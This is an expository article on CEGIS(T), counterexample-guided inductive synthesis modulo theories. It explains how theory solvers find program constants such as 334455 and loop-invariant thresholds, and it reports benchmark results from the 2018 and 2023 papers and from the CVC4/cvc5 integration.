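# CEGIS(T): counterexample-guided inductive synthesis modulo theories

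## How counterexamples guide program synthesis, and why constants are hard

CEGIS(T), or counterexample-guided inductive synthesis modulo theories, is a method for generating computer programs that provably meet a logical specification. Alessandro Abate, Cristina David, Pascal Kesseli, Daniel Kroening and Elizabeth Polgreen introduced it in *Counterexample Guided Inductive Synthesis Modulo Theories*, a 2018 paper for the International Conference on Computer Aided Verification (CAV). They wanted to generate programs that contain specific constants. A program may be correct with the constant 334455 and wrong with 334454. Plain CEGIS, the usual search method, can try such constants one at a time, so CEGIS(T) adds a solver that computes them.

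### Specifications and solvers

Program synthesis means constructing a program automatically from a description of what it must do. Here the description is a formula σ(P, x), which is true when program P behaves correctly on input x. The task is to find a P such that σ(P, x) holds for every x, or in logical notation:

∃P. ∀x. σ(P, x)

The specification constrains a program's result but leaves the method open. Abate and colleagues illustrate this with a program that rounds a 32-bit number x up to a power of two. For inputs below 2³¹, they require that f(x) & (−f(x)) = f(x), that f(x) ≥ x and that 2x ≥ f(x). The symbol & keeps only the 1-bits that two numbers have in common, so the equation holds only when f(x) is a power of two or zero. One short program that meets the specification subtracts 1 from x, merges the result with copies of itself shifted right by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 places in turn,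 and then adds 1. The shifts copy the highest 1-bit into every lower position, so adding 1 gives a power of two. Someone could easily write the specification without knowing those five shift distances.

The formula belongs to second-order logic because its unknown is a program and not just a number. Polgreen notes in her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Synthesis without Syntactic Templates* (2019), that the general problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every instance. Practical tools restrict the problem, and most use an SMT solver for parts of the work.

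An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether any values make a formula true, where the formula can involve integers, fixed-length strings of bits and other kinds of data. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues, 2025), a beginner's tutorial, starts with two equations about people's ages, a + 10 = 2b and b + 22 = 2a, for which the solver returns a = 18 and b = 14. If no values work, the solver reports "unsatisfiable". To prove that a statement always holds, one gives the solver the statement's negation. If the negation is unsatisfiable, the statement has no exceptions.

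### The plain CEGIS loop

Plain CEGIS splits the synthesis problem into two questions that are each easier than the whole. It keeps a store of inputs, which starts out empty or nearly so, and repeats these steps:

1. The synthesiser looks for a candidate P* that satisfies σ(P*, c) for every input c in the store. If no program under consideration does, the problem has no solution among them, and the loop stops.
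2. The verifier searches for an input x that satisfies ¬σ(P*, x), that is, an input on which the candidate breaks the specification.
3. If no such input exists, P* is correct on all inputs, and the loop returns it.
4. If one exists, it is a counterexample. It goes into the store, and the loop starts again from the first step.

The word "inductive" in the name refers to the first step, which generalises from a few inputs to a program meant to work on all inputs. This generalisation can be wrong, because the verifier alone guarantees correctness. An incorrect candidate slows the search but is never returned as the answer.

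The loop comes from program sketching, in which a programmer writes part of a program and leaves holes for a tool to fill. Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006), built it from two SAT solvers, which are simpler than SMT solvers and handle only true-or-false variables. One small example isolates the rightmost 0-bit of a word, so that 1010 0111 becomes 0000 1000. The programmer writes ~(x + ??) & (x + ??), where ~ flips every bit, and supplies a slow but obvious version of the function as the specification. The tool fills the holes with 0 and 1. It also generated the most complex part of an implementation of the AES encryption standard in about an hour.

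So the loop found constants from the beginning. But in sketching, the programmer supplied all the code around the holes, and in the 2006 benchmark runs each integer hole had five bits, so it had only 32 possible values.

Solar-Lezama and colleagues also gave a simple argument that their loop must end. A program with m input bits has 2^m possible inputs. Each counterexample is new, because the candidate already works on every input in the store, so after at most 2^m rounds the store contains every possible input. Jha and Seshia (2014) state in *Are There Good Mistakes?* that plain CEGIS also terminates with a correct program if the space of candidate programs is finite. This holds because each counterexample removes at least the candidate it refutes.

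With infinitely many candidates, the loop may run forever. Suppose the specification requires f(x) = x for all integers, and the candidates include the correct program along with every program of the form "return x if x is at most k, otherwise 0". A synthesiser that tries programs of this form first, in increasing order of k, will propose k = 0, then 1, then 2. Each fails at x = k + 1, but some larger k always fits any finite set of counterexamples, so the loop never reaches the correct program.

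Plain CEGIS can sometimes succeed even when there are infinitely many candidates. Jha and Seshia show, for example, that it can learn any rectangle on the integer grid. They also prove that a verifier that always returns the smallest counterexample would not let CEGIS solve more problems.

### Grammars, and the numbers they leave open

The user can make the search manageable by narrowing it. *Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Alur, Bodik and colleagues, 2013) gave this idea a standard form, usually abbreviated to SyGuS. Besides the specification, the user supplies a grammar, a set of rules defining which expressions may appear in the solution. The tool must then find an expression that the grammar allows and that meets the specification.

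The choice of grammar can determine whether a solution exists. Alur and colleagues consider the specification f(x, y) = f(y, x) and f(x, y) ≥ x. No program satisfies it if the grammar allows only sums of x, y and constants. Symmetry requires x and y to have the same coefficient. If that coefficient is nonzero, some choice of y makes the sum less than x. If it is zero, the sum is a constant, which some x exceeds. If the grammar allows conditionals, "if x ≥ y then x else y" is a solution.

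Grammars are good for specifying the shape of a program but much less useful for finding the constants in it. The 2013 definition lets a user write "Const" for an arbitrary constant, but the tool still has to find its value. In practice, benchmark writers tended to include the needed constants in the grammar. Abate and colleagues found that the grammars in the competition problems they used already contained every unusual constant the solutions needed. If the grammars had contained only the constants 0 and 1, a tool would have had to build each large number by arithmetic, which would make the program it was looking for much longer. Polgreen argues that supplying constants held the field back, because it left few algorithms able to find them.

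### The 334455 problem

Abate and colleagues show what goes wrong with a deliberately trivial problem. The function f(x) must be negative when x is below 334455 and zero from there on. To make it easier still, they assume that the form of the solution is known:

f(x) = if x < ? then −1 else 0

Only the threshold is missing. In the paper's example, the synthesiser first proposes the threshold 0. That candidate returns 0 at x = 0, where the result should be negative, so the verifier returns x = 0 as a counterexample. The synthesiser then tries the threshold 1, which handles x = 0 correctly but fails at x = 1. The threshold 2 fails at x = 2, and so on up to 334,454. The loop goes through 334,455 failed candidates before finding the right one.

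This run is unlucky because the verifier returns the lowest failing input each time. A threshold t that is too low fails on every input from t to 334454, and the verifier may return any of them. A counterexample c rules out all thresholds up to and including c, so the lowest failing input newly rules out only the current candidate. If the verifier had returned 334454 in the first round, it would have ruled out every threshold that is too low. Similarly, the input 335000 rules out thresholds above 335000, and 334455 rules out every threshold that is too high. Together, 334454 and 334455 leave exactly one threshold.

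Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, connect this gap to the teaching dimension from learning theory, which is roughly the number of examples a helpful teacher needs to single out any one program from a given class. They prove that when the class is finite, plain CEGIS needs at least this many counterexamples, though it can need more. An ordinary verifier returns the first failing input its search finds, which may not be the one a helpful teacher would choose.

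A synthesiser that always proposed the middle of the remaining range would also make this particular run short. Each failure would remove at least half of the remaining thresholds, so for 32-bit numbers it would finish within 33 proposals. But this strategy relies on the candidates being ordered by a single number, and plain CEGIS has no such ordering built in. Its synthesiser may propose any candidate that fits the store. In a realistic problem, the form of the solution isn't given either, so the synthesiser has to find the comparison and the two return values as well.

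### Why verification needs large constants

Constants like these are common when the thing to synthesise is a proof about another program. Abate and colleagues give a loop that starts with x = 0, adds 1 while x is at most 100000, and then asserts that x is below 100005. The assertion is true because the loop exits with x = 100001. To prove it without running the loop, a verification tool needs an invariant, a condition that holds when the loop starts and stays true after every pass. The invariant must also imply the assertion when the loop exits.

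Finding one is a synthesis problem. The unknown program is a test I(x) that returns true or false, and the specification has three parts:

- I(0) is true.
- If I(x) is true and x ≤ 100000, then I(x + 1) is true.
- If I(x) is true and x > 100000, then x < 100005.

The annual SyGuS competition has a track for such problems. According to *Results and Analysis of SyGuS-Comp'15* (2016), the track's format separates the starting condition, the effect of one pass and the final condition. The user supplies no grammar, so the tool may use any expression of linear integer arithmetic with conditionals.

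The 2018 paper gives x < 100002 as an invariant, which a person can find quickly. For plain CEGIS, the problem is in one way harder than the 334455 problem. Consider candidates of the form x < k. For every k from 1 to 100001, the second condition fails at exactly one input, x = k − 1, where x < k is true before the pass and false after it. That counterexample rules out no other positive threshold, and the verifier has no better one to return. A synthesiser that works upwards from small numbers must therefore fail 100,001 times on positive thresholds alone.

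The four thresholds from 100002 to 100005 all work, and the last gives the assertion itself. A tool that tried the numbers in the program's text would have solved this example quickly, just as it could have copied 334455 from the specification. Polgreen calls a constant "non-trivial" only if it appears in neither the specification nor the grammar and is hard to build from 0, 1 and the largest number the data type can hold. Both examples are easy by that standard. She adds that the invariants people find difficult often need constants that appear nowhere in the program being analysed.

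Proofs of other properties also need specific constants. *Synthesising Programs with Non-trivial Constants* (Abate, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023), the later journal article on CEGIS(T), gives the example of a loop that counts x from 0 to 1000. To prove that the loop stops, a tool can look for a ranking function, a quantity that stays positive while the loop runs and shrinks with each pass, such as 1000 − x. In the article's bug-finding example, a program starts with x = 0 and y = 10, raises both by 1 until x reaches 100000, and then wrongly asserts that y = x + 11. The proof that the assertion fails combines the condition y = x + 10 with the ranking function 100000 − x.

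Abate and colleagues ran two leading tools of the time on the loop that counts past 100000, and neither found an invariant within an hour. The tools were CVC4 version 1.5, an SMT solver with a built-in synthesiser, and the June 2017 version of EUSolver, which finds small expressions that work on parts of the input space and joins them together. Polgreen specifies that the tools had no grammar and ran on a 12-core machine with 96 GB of memory.

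CVC4 and EUSolver were both strong solvers, and CVC4 was especially good at invariants. Alur, Fisman and colleagues (2017), in *SyGuS-Comp 2017*, report that CVC4 solved 65 of the 74 problems in that year's invariant track, level with the best specialised tool, and that EUSolver solved 40. That competition also allowed an hour for each problem. Given these scores, the large constant is the most likely reason for the failure on such a short loop. The result dates from 2018 and applies to those two versions; CVC4's developers have since built a variant of CEGIS(T) into their solver.

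## How CEGIS(T) finds a program's constants

In CEGIS(T), the synthesiser proposes complete programs, as in plain CEGIS, but a theory solver helps find their constants. When a program fails, the solver keeps its structure, treats its constants as unknowns, and looks for values that make the program correct on every input. If it finds them, the search ends. If it proves that there are none, the synthesiser never has to try that structure again.

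### The model: DPLL(T)

Abate and colleagues based this division on DPLL(T), a method that many SMT solvers use. DPLL stands for Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who devised the SAT-solving algorithm that the method extends, and T stands for a theory such as linear arithmetic.

Given the formula (x > 5 or y > 5) and x < 3, DPLL(T) first replaces each inequality with a true-or-false variable, which gives (A or B) and C. A SAT solver then looks for an assignment that makes this simpler formula true, such as A, B and C all true. Next, a theory solver checks whether the corresponding inequalities can all hold at once. Here they can't, because x > 5 contradicts x < 3, so the SAT solver has to find a different assignment.

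The earliest SMT solvers excluded only the assignment that had just failed, so in the worst case they tried every assignment. In DPLL(T), the theory solver returns a more general constraint, which in this example is that A and C cannot both be true. This constraint holds whatever the value of B, and in a formula with 20 other variables it would exclude about a million assignments at once. Modern versions also call the theory solver before the SAT solver has assigned every variable, so they find contradictions sooner.

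Plain CEGIS resembles the earliest SMT solvers, because one counterexample may exclude only one candidate program. In CEGIS(T), the theory solver can exclude a program structure for every possible choice of constants.

### From a candidate to a skeleton

CEGIS(T) distinguishes four kinds of program. The examples come from the 334455 problem, in which f(x) must be negative when x < 334455 and zero when x ≥ 334455.

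- A candidate, P\*, meets the specification on every input in the store. If the store contains only x = 0, then f(x) = −2 is a candidate.
- A skeleton, P\*[?], is a candidate with a hole in place of each constant. The skeleton of f(x) = −2 is f(x) = ?.
- A generalised candidate, P\*[v], has a separate variable in each hole. Here it is f(x) = v1.
- A final solution meets the specification on every possible input. One example is "if x < 334455 then −1 else 0".

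The candidate f(x) = −2 fails because f(334455) must be 0. No other constant works either, and the theory solver can prove this in one step.

### The algorithm

CEGIS(T) repeats these steps, the first two of which come from plain CEGIS:

1. The synthesiser proposes a candidate P\*, which must now also satisfy any constraints from earlier rounds.
2. The verifier checks P\*. If it finds no counterexample, P\* is the answer.
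3. If P\* fails and contains constants, the theory solver forms P\*[v] and checks whether some values of v make σ(P\*[v], x) true for every x.
4. If such values exist, the algorithm puts them into the skeleton and returns the finished program.
5. If none exist, the algorithm blocks the skeleton by adding the constraint P[?] ≠ P\*[?] to the specification. It also stores the verifier's counterexample, and the next round begins.

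If P\* contains no constants or the specification lies outside the solver's theory, the algorithm skips the theory solver and only stores the counterexample, as plain CEGIS would.

The question in step 3 is easier than the original synthesis problem because its only unknowns are a few numbers. Abate and colleagues' implementation uses Boolean "selector" variables to determine which operators and operands the program contains, so it blocks a skeleton by constraining those variables.

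Blocking skeletons also removes one way plain CEGIS can run forever. Polgreen describes a synthesiser that starts with one-instruction programs and allows longer ones only when no shorter candidate is left. A finite set of operators gives finitely many skeletons of each length, even if infinitely many constants could fill them. So the search at each length must end if the theory solver always reaches a correct answer.

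### Fourier–Motzkin elimination

Abate and colleagues built two theory solvers. One uses Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes variables from a set of linear inequalities.

To remove a variable z, one rearranges every inequality that contains it into a lower or upper bound on z. A suitable z exists exactly when every lower bound is at most every upper bound, so one can replace those inequalities with these comparisons, which do not contain z.

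Polgreen gives this example:

2x + y + z ≤ 10
x + 2y + z ≥ 10
x + y ≤ 10

The first line gives the upper bound z ≤ 10 − 2x − y, and the second gives the lower bound z ≥ 10 − x − 2y. Pairing them gives 10 − x − 2y ≤ 10 − 2x − y, which simplifies to x ≤ y. The only other remaining condition is y ≤ 10 − x. Removing y in the same way leaves x ≤ 5, so the original system has a solution for exactly those values of x.

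The number of inequalities can grow quickly, since ten lower bounds and ten upper bounds produce a hundred new ones. The basic method also handles only inequalities that must all hold together, but specifications often contain "or". Splitting a formula into cases can produce exponentially many, so Abate and colleagues use a Boolean version of the procedure instead.

In CEGIS(T), the variable to remove is the program's input x. The theory solver starts from the statement that the generalised candidate has a counterexample:

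∃x. ¬σ(P\*[v], x)

Eliminating x leaves a formula E(v) about the constants alone. E(v) describes every choice of constants that fails, whereas a concrete counterexample shows only that one choice fails. The solver then looks for constants that satisfy ¬E(v).

Lemma 1 in the 2018 paper states that any such constants give a final solution. The proof is short. Elimination produces an equivalent formula, so E(v) is true exactly when some x breaks the specification. Negating both sides gives

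¬E(v) ≡ ∀x. σ(P\*[v], x)

and the right-hand side is the definition of a final solution. A corollary covers the other outcome. If no constants satisfy ¬E(v), then no constants make this skeleton correct, and the algorithm can safely block it.

### Solving the 334455 problem

The specification for the 334455 problem is:

(x ≥ 334455 or f(x) < 0) and (x < 334455 or f(x) = 0)

In the worked example of Abate and colleagues, the synthesiser first proposes f(x) = 0, which fails at x = 0. The generalised candidate is f(x) = v1. It has a counterexample if

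(x < 334455 and v1 ≥ 0) or (x ≥ 334455 and v1 ≠ 0).

Each half bounds x on only one side, so a suitable x always exists, and eliminating x leaves "v1 ≥ 0 or v1 ≠ 0". To avoid every counterexample, v1 would have to be both negative and zero, which is impossible. The theory solver therefore blocks the skeleton "?", which excludes all constant functions at once.

The synthesiser's next proposal is "if x < 100 then −3 else 1". It is correct at x = 0 but fails at x = 100, where the result should still be negative. The generalised candidate is "if x < v1 then v2 else v3", and it can go wrong in four ways:

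| Where the input lies | Wrong output | Condition left after eliminating x |
|---|---|---|
| x < 334455 and x < v1 | v2 ≥ 0 | v2 ≥ 0 |
| x < 334455 and x ≥ v1 | v3 ≥ 0 | v1 ≤ 334454 and v3 ≥ 0 |
| x ≥ 334455 and x < v1 | v2 ≠ 0 | v1 ≥ 334456 and v2 ≠ 0 |
| x ≥ 334455 and x ≥ v1 | v3 ≠ 0 | v3 ≠ 0 |

A correct program must avoid all four conditions. The top row requires v2 to be negative, and the bottom row requires v3 to be 0. Given those values, the second row requires v1 to be at least 334455 and the third requires it to be at most 334455, so v1 must be 334455. Any negative value works for v2, and the paper uses −1.

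The search does not start with the form of the solution, but it ends after two failed candidates, compared with 334,455 in the unlucky run of plain CEGIS. A different synthesiser might try other skeletons first, but the constants it guessed would make no difference, just as 100, −3 and 1 play no part in the calculation here.

The same calculation finds an invariant for the loop that counts past 100000. The generalised candidate x < v1 is false at the start if v1 ≤ 0. One pass of the loop can make it false if v1 ≤ 100001, and it fails to imply the assertion if v1 ≥ 100006. This leaves only the four values that work, 100002 to 100005. The solver can therefore find 100002 even though this number doesn't appear in the loop.

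### When elimination is not exact

Lemma 1 depends on E(v) being equivalent to the existence of a counterexample. Fourier–Motzkin elimination guarantees this for real numbers but not for integers, because the gap between a lower and an upper bound may contain no integer. *Omega Test*, a set of lecture slides by Hojjat (2010), gives the example 3 ≤ 2x ≤ 3. Elimination reduces it to 6 ≤ 6, which is true, but the only solution is x = 1.5.

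Neither CEGIS(T) paper discusses how this could affect the search, but a constructed example shows the problem. Suppose the specification is f(x) ≠ 2x for every integer x. Any odd constant is a correct program, since 2x is always even. If the synthesiser first proposes f(x) = 0, which fails at x = 0, the generalised candidate is f(x) = v1. Over the reals, x = v1/2 is a counterexample for every v1, so the theory solver finds that no constant works and blocks the skeleton, discarding infinitely many correct programs. The search could still find a longer program, such as x + x + 1, but if it allowed only constant programs, it would wrongly report failure.

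The error affects only the corollary. Every integer is also a real number, so constants that have no real counterexample have no integer counterexample either. Any constants the solver returns are therefore correct.

Many problems avoid the error altogether. For integer bounds ax ≤ α and β ≤ bx, with a and b positive, Hojjat gives a sufficient condition for an integer x to exist:

bα − aβ ≥ (a − 1)(b − 1)

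If a or b is 1, the right-hand side is zero and the condition becomes the ordinary Fourier–Motzkin one, aβ ≤ bα. In the 334455 and invariant problems, every coefficient of x is 1, so elimination is exact.

For other cases, there are methods designed for integers, such as the Omega test. *Decision Procedures* (Kroening and Strichman, 2007) presents Fourier–Motzkin elimination as a method for the reals, and the companion slides explain how the Omega test extends elimination to the integers. Pugh developed the test for compilers and found it fast enough for production use, although its worst-case running time is exponential.

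The CEGIS(T) papers describe only one adjustment for integers, which is to rewrite a strict inequality such as x < v1 as x ≤ v1 − 1. The authors' implementation, *fastsynth*, is mainly for bit-vector problems, and its README describes linear integer arithmetic as "less thoroughly tested". Neither the papers nor the README mentions a check that elimination is exact, so it is unclear whether the code guards against the error.

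### Using an SMT solver instead

The other theory solver is an off-the-shelf SMT solver. It receives the question from step 3 directly:

∃v. ∀x. σ(P\*[v], x)

If the formula is satisfiable, the solver returns the constants. If it is unsatisfiable, the algorithm blocks the skeleton. Because SMT solvers support many theories, this version is more general than Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which the paper uses only for linear arithmetic. A solver that reasons exactly about integers would also handle f(x) ≠ 2x correctly.

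The formula can still be hard to decide because the constants must work for all inputs. An SMT solver may need much longer to decide it than the synthesiser needs to find another candidate. In the 2023 version, Abate and colleagues therefore limit the solver to two seconds. If it runs out of time, CEGIS(T) uses the concrete counterexample for that round instead.

To reduce the number of timeouts, CEGIS(T) also splits the question into smaller ones. For each variable v that stands for a constant, let K be the constant's value in the failed candidate. One query adds v < K and another adds v > K. If either query succeeds, the solver has found a complete program. If one is unsatisfiable and the other times out, the algorithm excludes only the range the solver ruled out.

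The candidate "if x < 100 then −3 else 1" requires six queries. The query with v1 < 100 and the query with v3 > 1 have no solution, while each of the other four leads to a correct program. Polgreen ran the queries in parallel, and the 2023 version runs them one after another. Each query restricts only one variable, so a program with n constants needs 2n queries. Splitting every variable's range in the same query would make the number of queries grow exponentially.

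When a skeleton has only one hole, two unsatisfiable queries justify blocking it, because the verifier has already ruled out v = K. They are not enough when there are several holes. Suppose the failed candidate is "if x < 334455 then −3 else 1". Its threshold is already correct, so the queries v1 < 334455 and v1 > 334455 are both unsatisfiable. Blocking the skeleton then would discard the solution, which the query v3 < 1 can still find.

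Polgreen and the 2023 article both state the blocking rule only for a program with one variable. The general rule follows because a correct set of constants must differ from the failed set in at least one place, and so must satisfy at least one of the 2n queries. A full block is justified only when the solver has proved all of these queries unsatisfiable.

### Two related approaches

CVC4's single-invocation solver could already synthesise programs by reasoning directly about theories. It applies when the specification always calls the unknown function with the same arguments, such as f(x) throughout. A correct program then exists if every x has some acceptable output y. The solver tries to refute the opposite claim, that for some x every y is wrong. In the 334455 problem, the output −1 is wrong only if x ≥ 334455, and 0 is wrong only if x < 334455. No x satisfies both conditions, which refutes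 the claim and gives a program that returns −1 wherever −1 is acceptable and 0 elsewhere.

The single-invocation method therefore solves the 334455 problem easily, even though that problem illustrates the weakness of plain CEGIS. The method does not apply directly to invariants, because their specification involves I(0), I(x) and I(x + 1). CEGIS(T) does not have this restriction. Abate and colleagues also stress that CEGIS(T) keeps the synthesiser and the theory solver separate, so CEGIS can be combined with different theory solvers.

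Polgreen, Reynolds and Seshia (2021), in *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles*, opened the loop further to outside components. In their framework, a synthesiser can query oracles, which may be external programs whose inner workings it cannot inspect. One oracle in their tests compiles a candidate image transformation, runs it on a picture and returns the correct values for some of the pixels that came out wrong. The framework turns each answer into a logical constraint on the unknown function's behaviour.

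This covers many synthesis methods, but Polgreen and colleagues show that it can only approximate CEGIS(T). An oracle can generalise a candidate, search for constants and return a finished program if it finds them. If it finds none, it can return only a single counterexample. It cannot block the skeleton, because the constraints describe a function's behaviour, not how the program is written. For example, 5 and x − x + 5 compute the same function but have different skeletons. Polgreen and colleagues expect that constraining syntax would require context-sensitive grammars in the synthesis phase, and they leave this to future work.

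## How well CEGIS(T) worked in tests and inside CVC4

In its first tests, CEGIS(T) with an SMT solver solved 56 of 80 problems, compared with 35 for plain CEGIS. Most of the extra problems required finding loop invariants. In later tests inside CVC4, CEGIS(T) solved some problems that CVC4 otherwise missed, but it solved fewer in total than CVC4's usual method.

### The 2018 experiment

Abate and colleagues took bit-vector problems from the SyGuS competition and added problems about C programs. Some of these required an invariant that proves a program safe, and others required a proof that an assertion fails. They removed all the grammars, which would have revealed the constants, and allowed 600 seconds per problem.

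The prototype ran in four configurations. Two used CEGIS(T), one with Fourier–Motzkin elimination and the other with the SMT solver Z3. The other two used plain CEGIS, one with an incremental SAT solver, which keeps what it learns from one round to the next. The outside comparison was with CVC4 version 1.5, chosen partly because it had done well in the 2017 competition tracks that supply no grammar.

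| Configuration | Invariants (48) | Bit tricks and cryptography (6) | Comparisons (7) | Other (19) | Total (80) | Average seconds per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEGIS(T), SMT solver | 33 | 4 | 3 | 16 | 56 | 34.1 |
| CEGIS(T), Fourier–Motzkin | 16 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 33 | 51.8 |
| Plain CEGIS | 16 | 4 | 1 | 14 | 35 | 22.4 |
| Plain CEGIS, incremental | 16 | 5 | 1 | 14 | 36 | 42.4 |
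| CVC4 1.5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 11 | 30 | 1.3 |

Only the SMT version improved on plain CEGIS. The Fourier–Motzkin version solved no more invariant problems than plain CEGIS and two fewer of the "other" problems. Fourier–Motzkin elimination works only for linear arithmetic, and according to the 2023 article, trying to apply it slowed the prototype down on problems that plain CEGIS could solve. Abate and colleagues also estimated that running all four configurations in parallel on four cores would have solved 57 problems, one more than the SMT version alone.

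CVC4 was much faster than the prototype on the problems it solved, and it solved all seven comparison problems, which need long programs such as one that finds the largest of ten values. The prototype struggled with these because it searches every program of one length before it tries longer ones. But this strategy finds the shortest possible program, whereas many of CVC4's solutions were very large.

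Abate and colleagues also tried giving the synthesiser every constant that appeared in the problem, which helped plain CEGIS but not CEGIS(T). They left this option out of the published results and do not say how many more problems plain CEGIS solved with it. The 21-problem gap might therefore have been smaller if plain CEGIS had been given these constants.

The comparison with CVC4 has a similar weakness. Abate and colleagues knew of nobody who had used CVC4 to synthesise bit-vector functions without a grammar, so its developers may not have tested that use fully. To check whether a grammar would help, they ran CVC4 on 34 of the problems with a grammar containing the prototype's full instruction set and the constants 0 and 1. CVC4 solved only 10 of them and took longer on average.

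Other tools could not serve as a comparison. EUSolver lacked key bit-vector operations and solved nothing, and LoopInvGen, a strong invariant tool, did not support bit-vectors. Abate and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to other problems or to theories beyond the two they tested.

### The 2023 prototype results

For the 2023 journal article, the original team worked with four of CVC4's developers: Haniel Barbosa, Clark Barrett, Andrew Reynolds and Cesare Tinelli. Abate and colleagues tested the prototype on 83 problems, with a time limit of 1,800 seconds each. CEGIS(T) solved 42 problems with an SMT solver and 31 with Fourier–Motzkin elimination, while plain CEGIS solved 36.

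These totals are not directly comparable with those from 2018, because the problems, machine and time limit were different. But the SMT version's advantage again came from invariant problems, where it solved 23 of 47 and plain CEGIS solved 17. The two solved the same number of problems in every other category.

Incremental solving nearly doubled plain CEGIS's average time in the 2018 tests but halved it in the 2023 tests, while the number of problems solved hardly changed. In 2018, Abate and colleagues suggested that an incremental solver can get stuck in an unpromising part of the search because it starts each round from the state in which it ended the previous one.

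### Two ways to build CEGIS(T) into CVC4

CVC4 already had an enumerator, a component that generates candidate programs from a grammar. If the user supplies no grammar, CVC4 creates a default one. The enumerator saves time by skipping any expression that it can simplify to one it has already generated.

The first way of adding CEGIS(T) left the enumerator unchanged. When a candidate failed, CVC4 formed the candidate's skeleton and used its own SMT solver as the theory solver. But if no constants worked, CVC4 could not block the skeleton, because the enumerator produced only complete programs. The enumerator could then produce the same skeleton again with different constants.

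This approach could not always turn every constant into a hole. Suppose the failed candidate is 1 + 2x. Replacing both constants gives v1 + v2·x, which is nonlinear because it multiplies two variables. CVC4 did not handle nonlinear formulas efficiently when they had to hold for every x, so it replaced only the first constant and solved for v1 in v1 + 2x. If the correct program were 7 + 3x, the enumerator would still have to find the coefficient 3.

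Skipping equivalent expressions caused another problem. The enumerator discards x + 0 because it equals x, but the skeleton of x + 0 is x + ?, which also covers x + 5 and x + 334455. CVC4 could therefore discard a candidate whose skeleton would have led to the solution. It might still reach that skeleton through x + 1 if the grammar contained the constant 1.

The second approach puts the hole into the grammar as a single "any constant" symbol that replaces all the ordinary constants, so the enumerator generates skeletons directly. CVC4 can then block a skeleton once it has proved that no constants work. It also checks whether a skeleton is redundant based on everything the skeleton can express. It keeps x + ?, which can express more than x, but drops ? + ?, because the sum of two constants is another constant.

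CVC4's entry for the 2019 SyGuS competition included this technique under the name "constant repair". *CVC4SY for SyGuS-COMP 2019* (Reynolds, Barbosa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with the specification f(x) > x + 100. If the enumerator generates x + c, CVC4 checks whether some constant c makes x + c > x + 100 true for every x, and finds a value such as c = 101.

CVC4 won four of the competition's five tracks that year. Constant repair may have contributed, but the entry also had a much faster enumerator and a new method for invariants, so the result doesn't show how much constant repair helped.

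The developers eventually dropped the first approach in favour of the second. One advantage of the first was that it worked with divide-and-conquer synthesis. That method builds a program from smaller ones that are correct on some of the stored counterexamples, so it needs complete programs it can run.

### Results inside CVC4

Abate and colleagues tested the second approach on 2,296 problems from the SyGuS competition. They left out programming-by-example problems, for which CVC4 already had a specialised method, and switched off the single-invocation solver, which CEGIS(T) does not affect. When they kept a problem's grammar, they removed every constant except 0 and 1 and added a rule allowing any constant.

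The CVC4 tests compared CEGIS(T) with the solver's default method and with a version that copied constants from the problem into the grammar. Portfolio totals were calculated by counting the problems that at least one method in the portfolio solved. The "Portfolio" columns in this table combine the default and copying methods, first without CEGIS(T) and then with it.

| Problems | Number | Default | CEGIS(T) | Portfolio without CEGIS(T) | Portfolio with CEGIS(T) |
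|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invertibility conditions, with grammars | 128 | 94 | 101 | 94 | 102 |
| Invertibility conditions, without grammars | 160 | 103 | 107 | 105 | 112 |
| Conditional inverses | 289 | 256 | 258 | 256 | 258 |
| General problems | 540 | 275 | 237 | 277 | 281 |
| Invariants | 1,228 | 653 | 628 | 667 | 670 |
| Published total | 2,296 | 1,378 | 1,328 | 1,396 | 1,420 |

The problem counts for the article's separate groups add up to 49 more than the published total, and the solved counts add up to three more than published for every method. This doesn't change the differences between methods.

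On its own, CEGIS(T) solved 50 fewer problems than the default. Abate and colleagues explain that when a solution doesn't need large constants, looking for constants just adds work. Most of the losses were on general problems and on one of the four sets of invariant problems, where CEGIS(T) solved 175 and the default solved 203.

However, adding CEGIS(T) to the portfolio raised the total by 24 problems. Abate and colleagues say that these problems need large constants, which the default method could not realistically build from 0 and 1. The portfolio totals combine the results of separate runs, so they do not show how many problems one solver could solve by dividing the same time among three methods.

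Of the 24 extra problems, 15 concern invertibility conditions, which define when an equation has a solution. For example, the bit-vector equation x & s = t has a solution for x exactly when t & s = t. Conditions for other operations often need particular constants.

Only three of the 24 extra problems ask for invariants, although invariants had produced most of the prototype's gain, possibly because CVC4 already had other ways to find their constants. According to Reynolds and colleagues, CVC4 often started from the condition that had to hold at the end of a loop and searched only for what to add to it. For the loop that counts past 100000, the assertion x < 100005 is already an invariant, so there would be nothing to add.

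Copying constants from the problem also helped when combined with the default. Alone, it solved 1,369 problems, nine fewer than the default, because the extra constants enlarged the search. But the two methods solved different sets of problems, and together they solved 1,396, which is 18 more than the default alone. This simple technique added nearly as many problems to the default as CEGIS(T) then added to both.

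### What remains in cvc5

CVC4's successor, cvc5, still includes constant repair, which its settings page, *Options*, lists as on by default. Users can also set a time limit for each attempt, much like the prototype's two-second limit.

But the grammar that cvc5 generates by default has no "any constant" symbol. According to a comment in cvc5's 2021 source code, repair is impossible unless the grammar allows arbitrary constants. If that is still true, users who supply no grammar and keep the default settings get no benefit from constant repair. The setting "any-const" adds the symbol. Two other settings go further and build arithmetic expressions from general sums of terms or polynomials.

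Users who write their own grammar can ask for an arbitrary constant directly, using notation older than CEGIS(T). *Language to Specify Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (Raghothaman and Udupa, 2014), which first defined the SyGuS input format, lets users write "(Constant Int)" for any integer. CEGIS(T) only required the solver to treat this notation differently. The programming interface of cvc5, which follows version 2.1 of the format, still has a command that allows an arbitrary constant at a chosen place in a grammar.

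The simpler techniques are also on by default. cvc5 copies constants from the problem into the grammar and starts its search for an invariant from the condition that must hold at the end. Its fast enumerator also tries a limited number of constants at each program size, five by default. This is still guesswork, so it is poorly suited to finding a constant like 334455 unless it appears in the problem.

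### Searching with smaller numbers

Abate and colleagues describe an earlier technique by Cristina David, Daniel Kroening and Matt Lewis for finding constants. The synthesiser first looks for a program that works on short bit-vectors, where there are few possible constants. It then uses rules of thumb to extend the program and its constants to the full length. For example, it might replace the largest 8-bit number with the largest 32-bit number.

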